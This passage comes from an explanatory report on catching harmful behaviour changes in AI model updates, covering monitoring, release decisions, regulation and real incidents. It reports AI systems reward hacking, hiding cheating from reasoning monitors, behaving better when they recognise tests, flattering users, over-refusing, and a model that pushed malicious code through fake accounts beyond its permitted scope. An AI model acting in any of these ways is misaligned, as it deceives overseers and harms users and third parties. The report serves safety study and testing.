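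GPT-4o again became misaligned, but of the twelve open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion weights. The models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping an average of 93% of what they had learned about the task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

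That conclusion is a little too reassuring. They counted a model as safe if its decline was not statistically significant, the same weak standard used in claims of "no significant regression", so some of the models whose training was stopped early may have been slightly misaligned. A provider also has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop. In their tests with medical training data, stopping early avoided misalignment in only 67% of cases.

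Insecure code also seems to be a relatively weak cause of misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did, though the way the researchers generated the advice may explain this. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to find in training data.

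Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found a similar difference in a small model. In one run, Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time after training on insecure code. After training on subtly false medical, legal and security advice, it did so 29.2% of the time. A small model that withstands training on insecure code may therefore still become misaligned when trained on other data.

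### Side effects of ordinary training

Training on harmless data can make a model less safe. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, and then sent it their 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and 31.8% got the worst score. Adding 250 examples of safe behaviour to the training data lowered this to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples didn't lower it further, and the model remained less safe than the original.

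These experiments are from 2023, and later results vary. *Objective Matters* (2026) measured how training on school maths affected traits such as narcissism in Llama 3.1 8B. Most shifts were small enough to be due to chance. A training method that penalised KL divergence from the original model, as anchoring does, caused almost no shift. But personality questions and harmful requests test different things, so these results don't contradict the earlier finding about refusals.

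Misalignment can also come from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that learned to do this in real coding environments. According to Kaplan, the model then became misaligned on six evaluations, including tests for sabotage and for pretending to be aligned. Between 40% and 80% of its misaligned responses had misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer.

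More safety training in chat conversations made the model look aligned in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A provider could easily mistake this for a successful repair.

These side effects may occur because further training erodes a model's earlier safety training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, the models that started out best aligned declined the most, which fits this explanation, although such models may simply be more sensitive to any training. If erosion is the cause, then after any update, however narrow, a provider should retest everything its safety training was meant to achieve.

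### Where to look for spread

Testers should vary the context of their prompts as well as the behaviours they test for. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that emergent misalignment can remain after common remedies but appear only in certain contexts. Versions of GPT-4o trained partly on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the prompt contained a code template, even if the question was not about code. The effect was smaller when the prompt only mentioned a Python programmer. A deployer that sells a programming assistant would therefore underestimate the problem if it tested only with plain chat questions.

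Deliberate triggers can hide much more of a model's harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful instructions unless three nonsense words followed them. The trained model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful instructions without the nonsense words and 63.3% of those with them.

Records of real use can reveal failures in contexts that nobody thought to test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases of Claude breaking into outside systems during tests. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A quick scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The wider search found the same four incidents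 and no others as serious.

A deployer can use the same two stages on a smaller scale, with a filter that is cheap to run followed by a careful reading of what it flags. But the search can only find problems that the filter picks up. Filtering for internet access works well for finding break-ins, but it would miss a model that had started lying to users in ordinary conversations.

### Persona vectors and trait monitors

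People with access to a model's weights can also look for harmful change in its internal activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), each is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery, making up facts or harmful intent. Measuring how far training has moved a model's activations along these directions can show which traits have become stronger.

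Nghiem and colleagues use seven traits at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, flattery, confidence and willingness to accept correction. Their monitor works as follows:

1. For each trait $t$, give the original model system prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, each with 30 questions. The average activations are $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$, and the trait's direction is

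$$d_t = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\|\bar h^+ - \bar h^-\|}$$

2. During training, regularly run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations. If the average was $\bar h^{(0)}$ before training and is now $\bar h^{(k)}$, the model has moved along the trait's direction by

$$\Delta s_t = (\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}) \cdot d_t$$

3. Use the seven movements to predict the share of misaligned answers. The prediction formula comes from earlier training runs in which the researchers measured that share directly.
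4. Raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

They calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The test covered 468 *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved during training). The table compares the monitor with other signals on the same checkpoints.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
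| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

If a provider released 50 updates, one of them harmful, and the same error rates applied, the persona vector would flag about 12 of the 49 harmless updates and the trait monitor would flag about one.

A matched experiment provides the strongest evidence that the monitor separates harmful from harmless training. The researchers trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. The models gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time after training on the dangerous advice, compared with less than 0.5% after training on the safe answers. The monitor missed 6.2% of the checkpoints trained on dangerous advice and flagged 0.9% of those trained on safe answers.

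Training on safe advice still moved the models a long way. Llama's activations moved 72% as far as they did with dangerous advice, but the predicted rate of misaligned answers was only 21% as high. The pattern across all seven traits therefore provides information that the size of the movement does not. This may explain why Kaplan, who measured traits individually, found that harmless training moved them too.

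The monitor is much less reliable outside the conditions used to calibrate it. It missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when training adjusted all the weights instead of a small added set. On a larger Qwen model, a version calibrated on other models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and recalibrating it on that model lowered the miss rate to 16%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training started.

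The calibration data must include examples of dangerous training. When the researchers removed all examples of harmful advice, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, and when they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%. The monitor could therefore miss a new kind of harmful training.

The monitor also gives little early warning. In 24 dangerous training runs, it raised the alarm before the model's answers crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main benefit is that a provider can check every few training steps using little compute, and run the full test batteries when the monitor flags a change.

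### When less visible cheating looks like less cheating

A drop in bad behaviour can be misleading if the measurement depends on the model revealing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*.

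During training, words connected with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

If those features are a fair guide to how much the model cheated, there were 126 cases of cheating at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned cases would have risen from 11 to about 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to about 80. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned cheating about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning it.

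Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model penalised for its reasoning also learned to keep misbehaving while writing innocent-looking reasoning. A fall in admitted cheating after an update is therefore good news only if a check of the work itself, such as hidden tests for a program, also shows less cheating.

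### When a model recognises the test

A new version may also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could attack computer systems. During the testing, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The model had intentionally been given internet access and had its usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs.

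AISI (2026) replayed the situation in simulations and found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the test.

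To see how large this effect could be, suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. If the old version recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate is 8.4%. If the new version recognises 60%, its rate is 5.2%. The measured rate has fallen by more than a third, although the new version is just as likely as the old one to misbehave in situations it doesn't recognise as tests.

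Models appear to be recognising tests more often. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

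The evidence on that point is mixed. Kaplan found no less drift on the prompts that looked most like tests than on the others, and cites a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Both findings come from particular experiments, and neither explains why the newer Claude models attacked less.

A useful first check is to separate the runs in which a model mentions a test from those in which it doesn't, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Replaying requests from real use makes tests harder to recognise. Researchers with access to the weights can also try to suppress the recognition. Kaplan describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

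Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating Mythos 5's attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. They found that it often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, but gave invalid grounds for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

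### When people agree on the facts but not on the verdict

People sometimes agree on the measurements but still disagree about whether a change is harmful. Suppose an update cuts the share of harmful fraud requests that the assistant helps with from 2% to 1%, but raises the share of harmless fraud questions it refuses from 3% to 8%. With 500 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless questions a month, the update prevents 5 harmful answers and causes 500 more unnecessary refusals, or 100 for each harmful answer prevented.

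Many businesses would reject that exchange if the harmful answers only helped with petty fraud. Almost everyone would accept the exchange if each harmful answer could help someone build a biological weapon. Questions about drug doses or weaknesses in software fall between these extremes, and people can reasonably disagree about them. Refusals and harmful answers also affect different people. A refusal hurts the nurse who can't get an answer, while a harmful answer may hurt a stranger.

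Fewer refusals can be just as contentious. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 refused to help with AI safety research much less often than earlier models. This is useful to researchers, who sometimes need a model to write deceptive or dangerous material for a test. But it could also help someone pretending to be a researcher, so a security team might have preferred the refusals.

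People can disagree more deeply about control. If an agent refuses its operator's order to delete records of an accident, some people will think it has become harder to control and others will think it has become more honest. A test battery can score the refusal only after someone has decided which answer is right. Kaplan avoided this problem by using only questions whose aligned answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute, which makes the scores easier to defend but leaves out the disputed cases. Testers can still measure those cases by reporting how often each version refuses such an order, without labelling either answer as aligned. Each deployer can then apply its own limit.

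## Accepting, rolling back and disclosing an update

After measuring a behaviour, a deployer has to decide whether to keep the new version. The decision depends on whether the behaviour changed and how its rate compares with the specification limit. The table combines these two findings for a behaviour with an upper limit, such as harmful compliance.

| 95% interval for the new version's rate | No change detected | Change detected |
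|---|---|---|
| Entirely within the limit | Accept the version. | Accept it if the declared update explains the change, then calculate new control limits. Otherwise, keep it in use and look for the cause. |
| Includes the limit | Collect more answers. If the harm is severe, restrict the feature in the meantime, because the old version may be no safer. | Collect more answers. If the harm is severe, go back to the old version in the meantime. If it is minor, keep the new one until a fixed date. |
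| Entirely outside the limit | Repair or withdraw the feature. Going back to the old version probably won't help. | Reject the version or roll it back, provided that the old one is within the limit. |

In the running example, with a 4% limit and 1,400 answers from one week, a version with 28 harmful answers belongs in the top row. A version with 80 belongs in the bottom row, with an interval from 4.6% to 7.1%. With 45, the interval runs from 2.4% to 4.3%, which includes the limit, so the result is inconclusive. If a second week gave the same result, the interval would narrow to 2.6% to 3.9%, and the deployer could accept the version. A deployer that plans to keep adding answers until the interval no longer includes the limit needs an anytime-valid bound.

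The deployer's default for undecided cases needs a deadline, because otherwise a doubtful version can stay in use for months while people wait for better data. OpenAI has used a strict default for its most serious risks. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

One update can also put different behaviours in different rows. Suppose a new version brings help with weapons back within its limit but raises help with petty fraud from 2% to 5%. Rolling back would restore the more serious failure, so the deployer would do better to keep the new version and filter fraud requests until the provider fixes the fraud behaviour.

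### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, a provider sends a small random share of requests to the new version and raises the share as good results come in. The release can start with a shadow run, in which the new version answers copies of real requests and nobody outside the company sees the answers. A shadow run can't fully test an agent, because the agent's actions would have real effects.

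Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if the update is bad. For example, a provider might receive a million dangerous requests a month and release an update that raises the share of them that get real help from 1% to 3%. A full release would produce 20,000 extra harmful answers in a month, while a release to 1% of traffic would produce about 7 in a day. The provider could score the roughly 333 answers from that day, which would include 10 harmful ones on average instead of 3. If the scorer makes no mistakes, an alarm set to go off at 8 or more harmful answers would detect the increase 78% of the time, and would go off about 2% of the time when there was no increase.

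A small deployer learns much less this way. The deployer in the running example gets 500 fraud requests a month, so a 5% stage would cover 25 of them. Even if the new version gave harmful help 6% of the time, there would be a 21% chance of seeing no harmful answers in a month. The deployer therefore has to rely on its test battery for this behaviour, but can use the stages to catch faults the battery doesn't cover.

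A provider's staged release can also make its customers' tests misleading. If an alias sends 5% of requests to a new version that fails 6% of the time and the rest to an old version that fails 2% of the time, a deployer testing the alias will measure a failure rate of about 2.2%. The deployer could conclude that the update is harmless when it has mostly tested the old version.

### Holding on to the old version, and losing it

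Only the provider can roll back an update for everyone, because it controls the weights, filters, router and system prompt. A deployer can reverse its own changes and choose among the versions the provider still serves. If it returns to an older version after rewriting its prompts for the new one, it has to restore the old prompts too. Someone using a chat page usually can't reverse a change or choose a version.

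To keep using an old version, a deployer needs a name that always refers to the same snapshot. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall surveyed use dated or versioned names, but only five document a way to pin an exact snapshot. Two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently refers to. Pinning doesn't prevent changes to the provider's filters or router, and a deployer can't roll those changes back.

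The old version may then disappear when the provider retires it, though another host sometimes keeps it longer. Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it, and kept one of Cohere's Command R models for eleven months after Cohere retired it. Moving to another host gives the deployer more time, but that host may use different filters or numerical precision, so the deployer should rerun its test battery there before relying on the new host.

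A deployer can reject an update and keep using the old version only until the old version is retired. After that, it has to choose between the new version, a different model and no product at all. It should therefore note the old version's retirement date and finish comparing the two versions before then, while both can still answer the same prompts. An open model whose weights the deployer has saved is a more durable fallback, if it is within the limits.

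### Matching a served model to its safety tests

Deployers often lack the means to test for severe dangers, so they rely on the provider's published results. Those results are useful only if they describe the version the deployer is calling. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that an audit expires when the provider replaces the model or changes how it is delivered, but nothing in the audit result shows this.

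Abraham and Bucknall examined how far outsiders can check this. They scored the nine providers on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, retirement, safety tests and outside monitoring, and scored seven hosting companies on four further questions. The providers averaged 44% of the points. Meta scored lowest, with 8 points, and OpenAI highest, with 23 out of 37. Seven providers publish numerical safety results, but none of the nine offers a way to match an API response to the version the provider evaluated.

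OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which dated API snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced each result. Anthropic comes closest to providing this information. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers still have only Anthropic's word that the API is serving that snapshot with the same prompt and filters.

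A better link is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A tester who records the hash can request the same version later, provided that Replicate actually runs the version the hash identifies. No other company in the survey offers an equivalent.

Outsiders could run their own tests instead, but six of the nine providers forbid benchmarking in their terms or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover it. Cohere, which scored among the highest for disclosure, bans benchmarking outright. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under a clause on competing products, and benchmarking was one of its concerns, according to press reports. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

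One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence for each score. The scores cover only what companies make public, so a company with a low score may still test its models well.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall also propose replacing vague legal terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
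|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety battery, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation, and possibly have the model's legal classification reconsidered |
| Drift | A large enough shift in answers to a big set of prompts, such as a change in their content or in how often they follow a required format | Update the model's documentation |
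| Component | Any change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computation per answer or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because nobody has to measure anything or decide what counts as a large change. It would also have covered changes that don't alter the weights, such as the prompt that made Claude Code's answers shorter and its code worse. But a provider that adjusts its router every day would produce a long log, and readers would need the drift results to find the entries that matter.

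The other two triggers depend on thresholds that nobody has set. Abraham and Bucknall call theirs illustrative and accept that providers could game them. The capability trigger also has a second problem, which is that either a rise or a fall in refusals can set it off. A provider that taught its model to refuse more weapons requests could therefore have to complete a full evaluation, while one whose model became more flattering might only have to update a document. Specification limits for each behaviour would fix this, because a provider's obligations could then depend on whether the change was harmful.

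### When current rules require a new evaluation

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose* models, which can perform many kinds of task. The strictest of these rules cover models with *systemic risk*, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses this risk.

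In the European Commission's view, a provider's own update never creates a new general-purpose model. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after starting its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider must still keep its documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks.

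The guidelines' threshold for modifications applies only to other companies that alter the model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties, limited to its own modification, if it causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach this threshold. Because the test measures computing power rather than capability or risk, a small fine-tune that removed a model's safety training would fall far below it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission has enforced the underlying duties, with fines if necessary, since 2 August 2026.

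The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to comply, comes closer to a behavioural test. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider that accepts a model's systemic risks must write down why and list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It must reassess the model if something has "materially undermined" the reasoning, such as a material change in the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances". Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances include the tools it can use. A provider that makes such a change on purpose must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. A staged release to customers would probably count as reaching the market, so it could not replace the assessment.

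The Code sets no numerical threshold for "materially". Its examples of material changes include further training, new tools and more computation per answer. Less computation can matter too, since Kaplan found drift in Qwen that appeared only with reasoning switched off. Providers must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each updated report needs a changelog with a version number and date. A deployer may never see the report, because it goes to the AI Office.

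California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to the National Law Review, the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and treats those with revenues above $500 million a year as large. The section doesn't define how much modification is substantial. Instead, each large developer must explain in its own published framework how it decides. Outsiders can hold the developer to that written standard, but developers can choose very different ones. Anthropic used the same phrase when it argued that developers should update their safety reports "if models are substantially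 modified".

Developers' own safety frameworks are mostly based on what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares policies from twelve developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies share the use of capability thresholds, beyond which a model would pose severe risks without new safeguards. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian law and the EU Code. Before deployment, OpenAI tests whether a model's risks have reached a "new risk tier". One tier covers models that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, also mainly describe what a model can do, such as evade monitoring. An update that made a model more likely to do something it could already do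 might therefore leave it in the same tier.

None of these rules would clearly apply if an update raised the deployer's rate of harmful help with petty fraud from 2% to 5%. The update might use little computing power and add no dangerous capability. The Code counts a change in propensities only if it undermines the case for accepting a large-scale risk. OpenAI's framework, for instance, covers harms on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Providers and deployers are left to set their own limits on ordinary declines in honesty or refusals.

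### Drift records for research

Researchers who use hosted models face the same problem, because a result may not hold once the provider changes the model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) measured this for AI systems that review scientific papers. The share of papers the model would accept fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, on 183 random submissions, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini, on 60. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. If a study reported only that "Claude Opus" had reviewed its papers, without giving the version, readers could not interpret the verdicts.

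*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that several of the papers name a closed model but don't give the date of the run. One person checked only twelve papers, so this doesn't show how common the omission is.

A 2026 position paper, *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, proposes that the International Conference on Machine Learning require authors whose main claims rely on a hosted model to attach a small drift record. The record would include a short set of test prompts for properties that should stay constant, such as answer format, tool calls or refusals. It would also include a machine-readable description of the model and settings, and a script that reruns the prompts so that a later reader whose results differ can check whether the model has changed. The paper also recommends that providers give behaviour its own version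 numbers and publish machine-readable changelogs.

Such a record would take little effort to keep, but a few prompts can't detect a small change in a rate. It is most useful for explaining why a result no longer reproduces. A reader would need the original study's full set of prompts to measure how much the behaviour had changed.

The level of detail in published data also matters. *The Moving Target* (2026), a study of how trust scores change between releases of open models, stored only total counts, so readers can't use its data to compare two versions prompt by prompt, which is more sensitive than comparing totals. The study's software now saves each result.

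*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends recording the provider, model, version, date, numerical precision, batch size and hardware, and rerunning a fixed set of labelled examples whenever one of the main settings changes. Together with the needs of a release decision, this suggests that a useful change record contains:

- the exact model name that the API returned, any alias used, the host, and the date and time of each run
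- the system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting, tools and filters, with precision, batch size and hardware where known
- what changed, when, and what the update was meant to affect
- the versions of the test battery, scorer and specification, with the limits and tolerances fixed before the test
- every prompt, raw answer and label for both the old and new versions
- the measured rates with confidence intervals, the null-test results and the minimum detectable drift
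- the decision, who made it and why, including any behaviour on which the data could not decide
- the fallback version, its retirement date and the date of the next review.

Outsiders can't fill in every line of the record for a closed model. Customers usually can't see the precision, batch size or filters behind an API. Chishti and colleagues tested Claude through its web page and could record only the visible model name and the time. Writing "unknown" is still useful, because later readers can then see which causes of a difference they can't rule out.

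## What real updates showed about the checks

Several companies have published accounts of updates that passed their checks and then made a product worse. Outsiders have also caught changes by testing the same product on different dates.

### OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

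The update did well on almost every check. The results of OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and a small number of real users seemed to like the new version in a trial. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

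OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Staff watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI has since added flattery tests to its release process. Even a small set of these tests would probably have caught this update. If the old version praised a bad plan 10% of the time and the new one 25% (invented rates, because OpenAI's account gives none), about 100 prompts per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. A larger user trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The testers' unease was more useful. OpenAI could have held the update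 back while someone wrote prompts to find out what felt wrong. A deployer should treat any undecided result about a serious behaviour the same way.

### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the reply bot's system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic, and Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, IT-Online reported. It also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

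Publishing the prompts didn't prevent a worse failure. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that runs before Grok answers, and the update unexpectedly brought back old instructions (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said these instructions made Grok susceptible to the posts it was reading, including extremist ones. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the bot.

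xAI's apology put the cause entirely outside the language model, but there is some evidence against this. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that a few days earlier xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 12 July, Musk wrote that hours of work on Grok's instructions had not solved the problem, and he blamed "too much garbage" in the underlying model (Maginative). The old instructions may therefore have exposed a weakness that was already in the weights.

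The apology doesn't mention any test that the July update had passed. The two failures would probably have needed different tests. In May, sending the reply bot a few dozen everyday questions might have been enough to reveal the problem, because Grok was changing the subject. In July, the same questions could have produced normal answers, since the trouble came from other people's posts. A useful set of tests would have included conversations that already contained extremist posts. It would also have had to run more than once a day, because a daily test had only a two in three chance of falling within those 16 hours.

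Neither failure required much statistics to detect, because a single reply praising Hitler would exceed any sensible limit. A simpler software check might have caught both before Grok answered anyone, by comparing the full instructions sent to the model with the version reviewers approved and blocking any difference.

### Claude's serving bugs in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's answers worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one sent requests to the wrong servers, one put odd characters or broken code into answers, and one made the system choose poorer responses too often. None involved a change to the weights. The programmer Willison (2025) noted on his blog that Anthropic also denied ever lowering quality to cope with demand.

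The first fault began on 5 August, and Anthropic did not fix it until 4 September. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, according to Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial copy of the company's report. Users complained during these weeks, but the decline at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

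An overall average would have been a poor way to find this fault. Suppose Claude failed 10% of test tasks on the right servers and 30% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise only to 10.16%, and detecting that would take more than half a million answers from before the change and as many from after it. With 16% misrouted, the rate would be 13.2%, and about 1,600 answers from each period would be enough. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would have taken only about 60 answers from each. Anthropic would therefore probably have caught the fault weeks earlier if it had kept a separate chart for each type of server.

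The fault also affected users unequally. By Anthropic's count, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and once that happened, their later messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. Some people therefore got many bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and both groups described their experience accurately.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Complaints about Claude rose again in March 2026, this time about its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to the lower reasoning setting and the system prompt change described earlier, and to a bug introduced between the two. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but couldn't at first tell the complaints from ordinary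 variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problem.

Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning setting on 4 March because the tool sometimes spent so long reasoning that it seemed frozen. Better detection wouldn't have helped, because the company's tests had already measured the slight loss of quality. Anthropic could have asked a sample of users beforehand how much quality they would give up for speed, and used their answers to set the largest acceptable loss.

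On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save users money by clearing Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it at every later turn instead, so Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had chosen to do what it was doing. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and trial use by staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from the people looking for it, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April. Tests that used only fresh conversations could not have revealed the problem, but a test that continued an idle session for several turns after the hour had passed probably would have.

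The system prompt instruction, added on 16 April, told Claude Code to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. The 3% drop in quality appeared only when Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model completes 80% of tasks, detecting a fall to 77% takes about 2,900 independent tasks per version, or fewer if both versions do the same tasks. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to the prompt. It has also promised to gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence, and wants more of its staff to use the same build as the public.

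### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known outside comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took the paper as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable.

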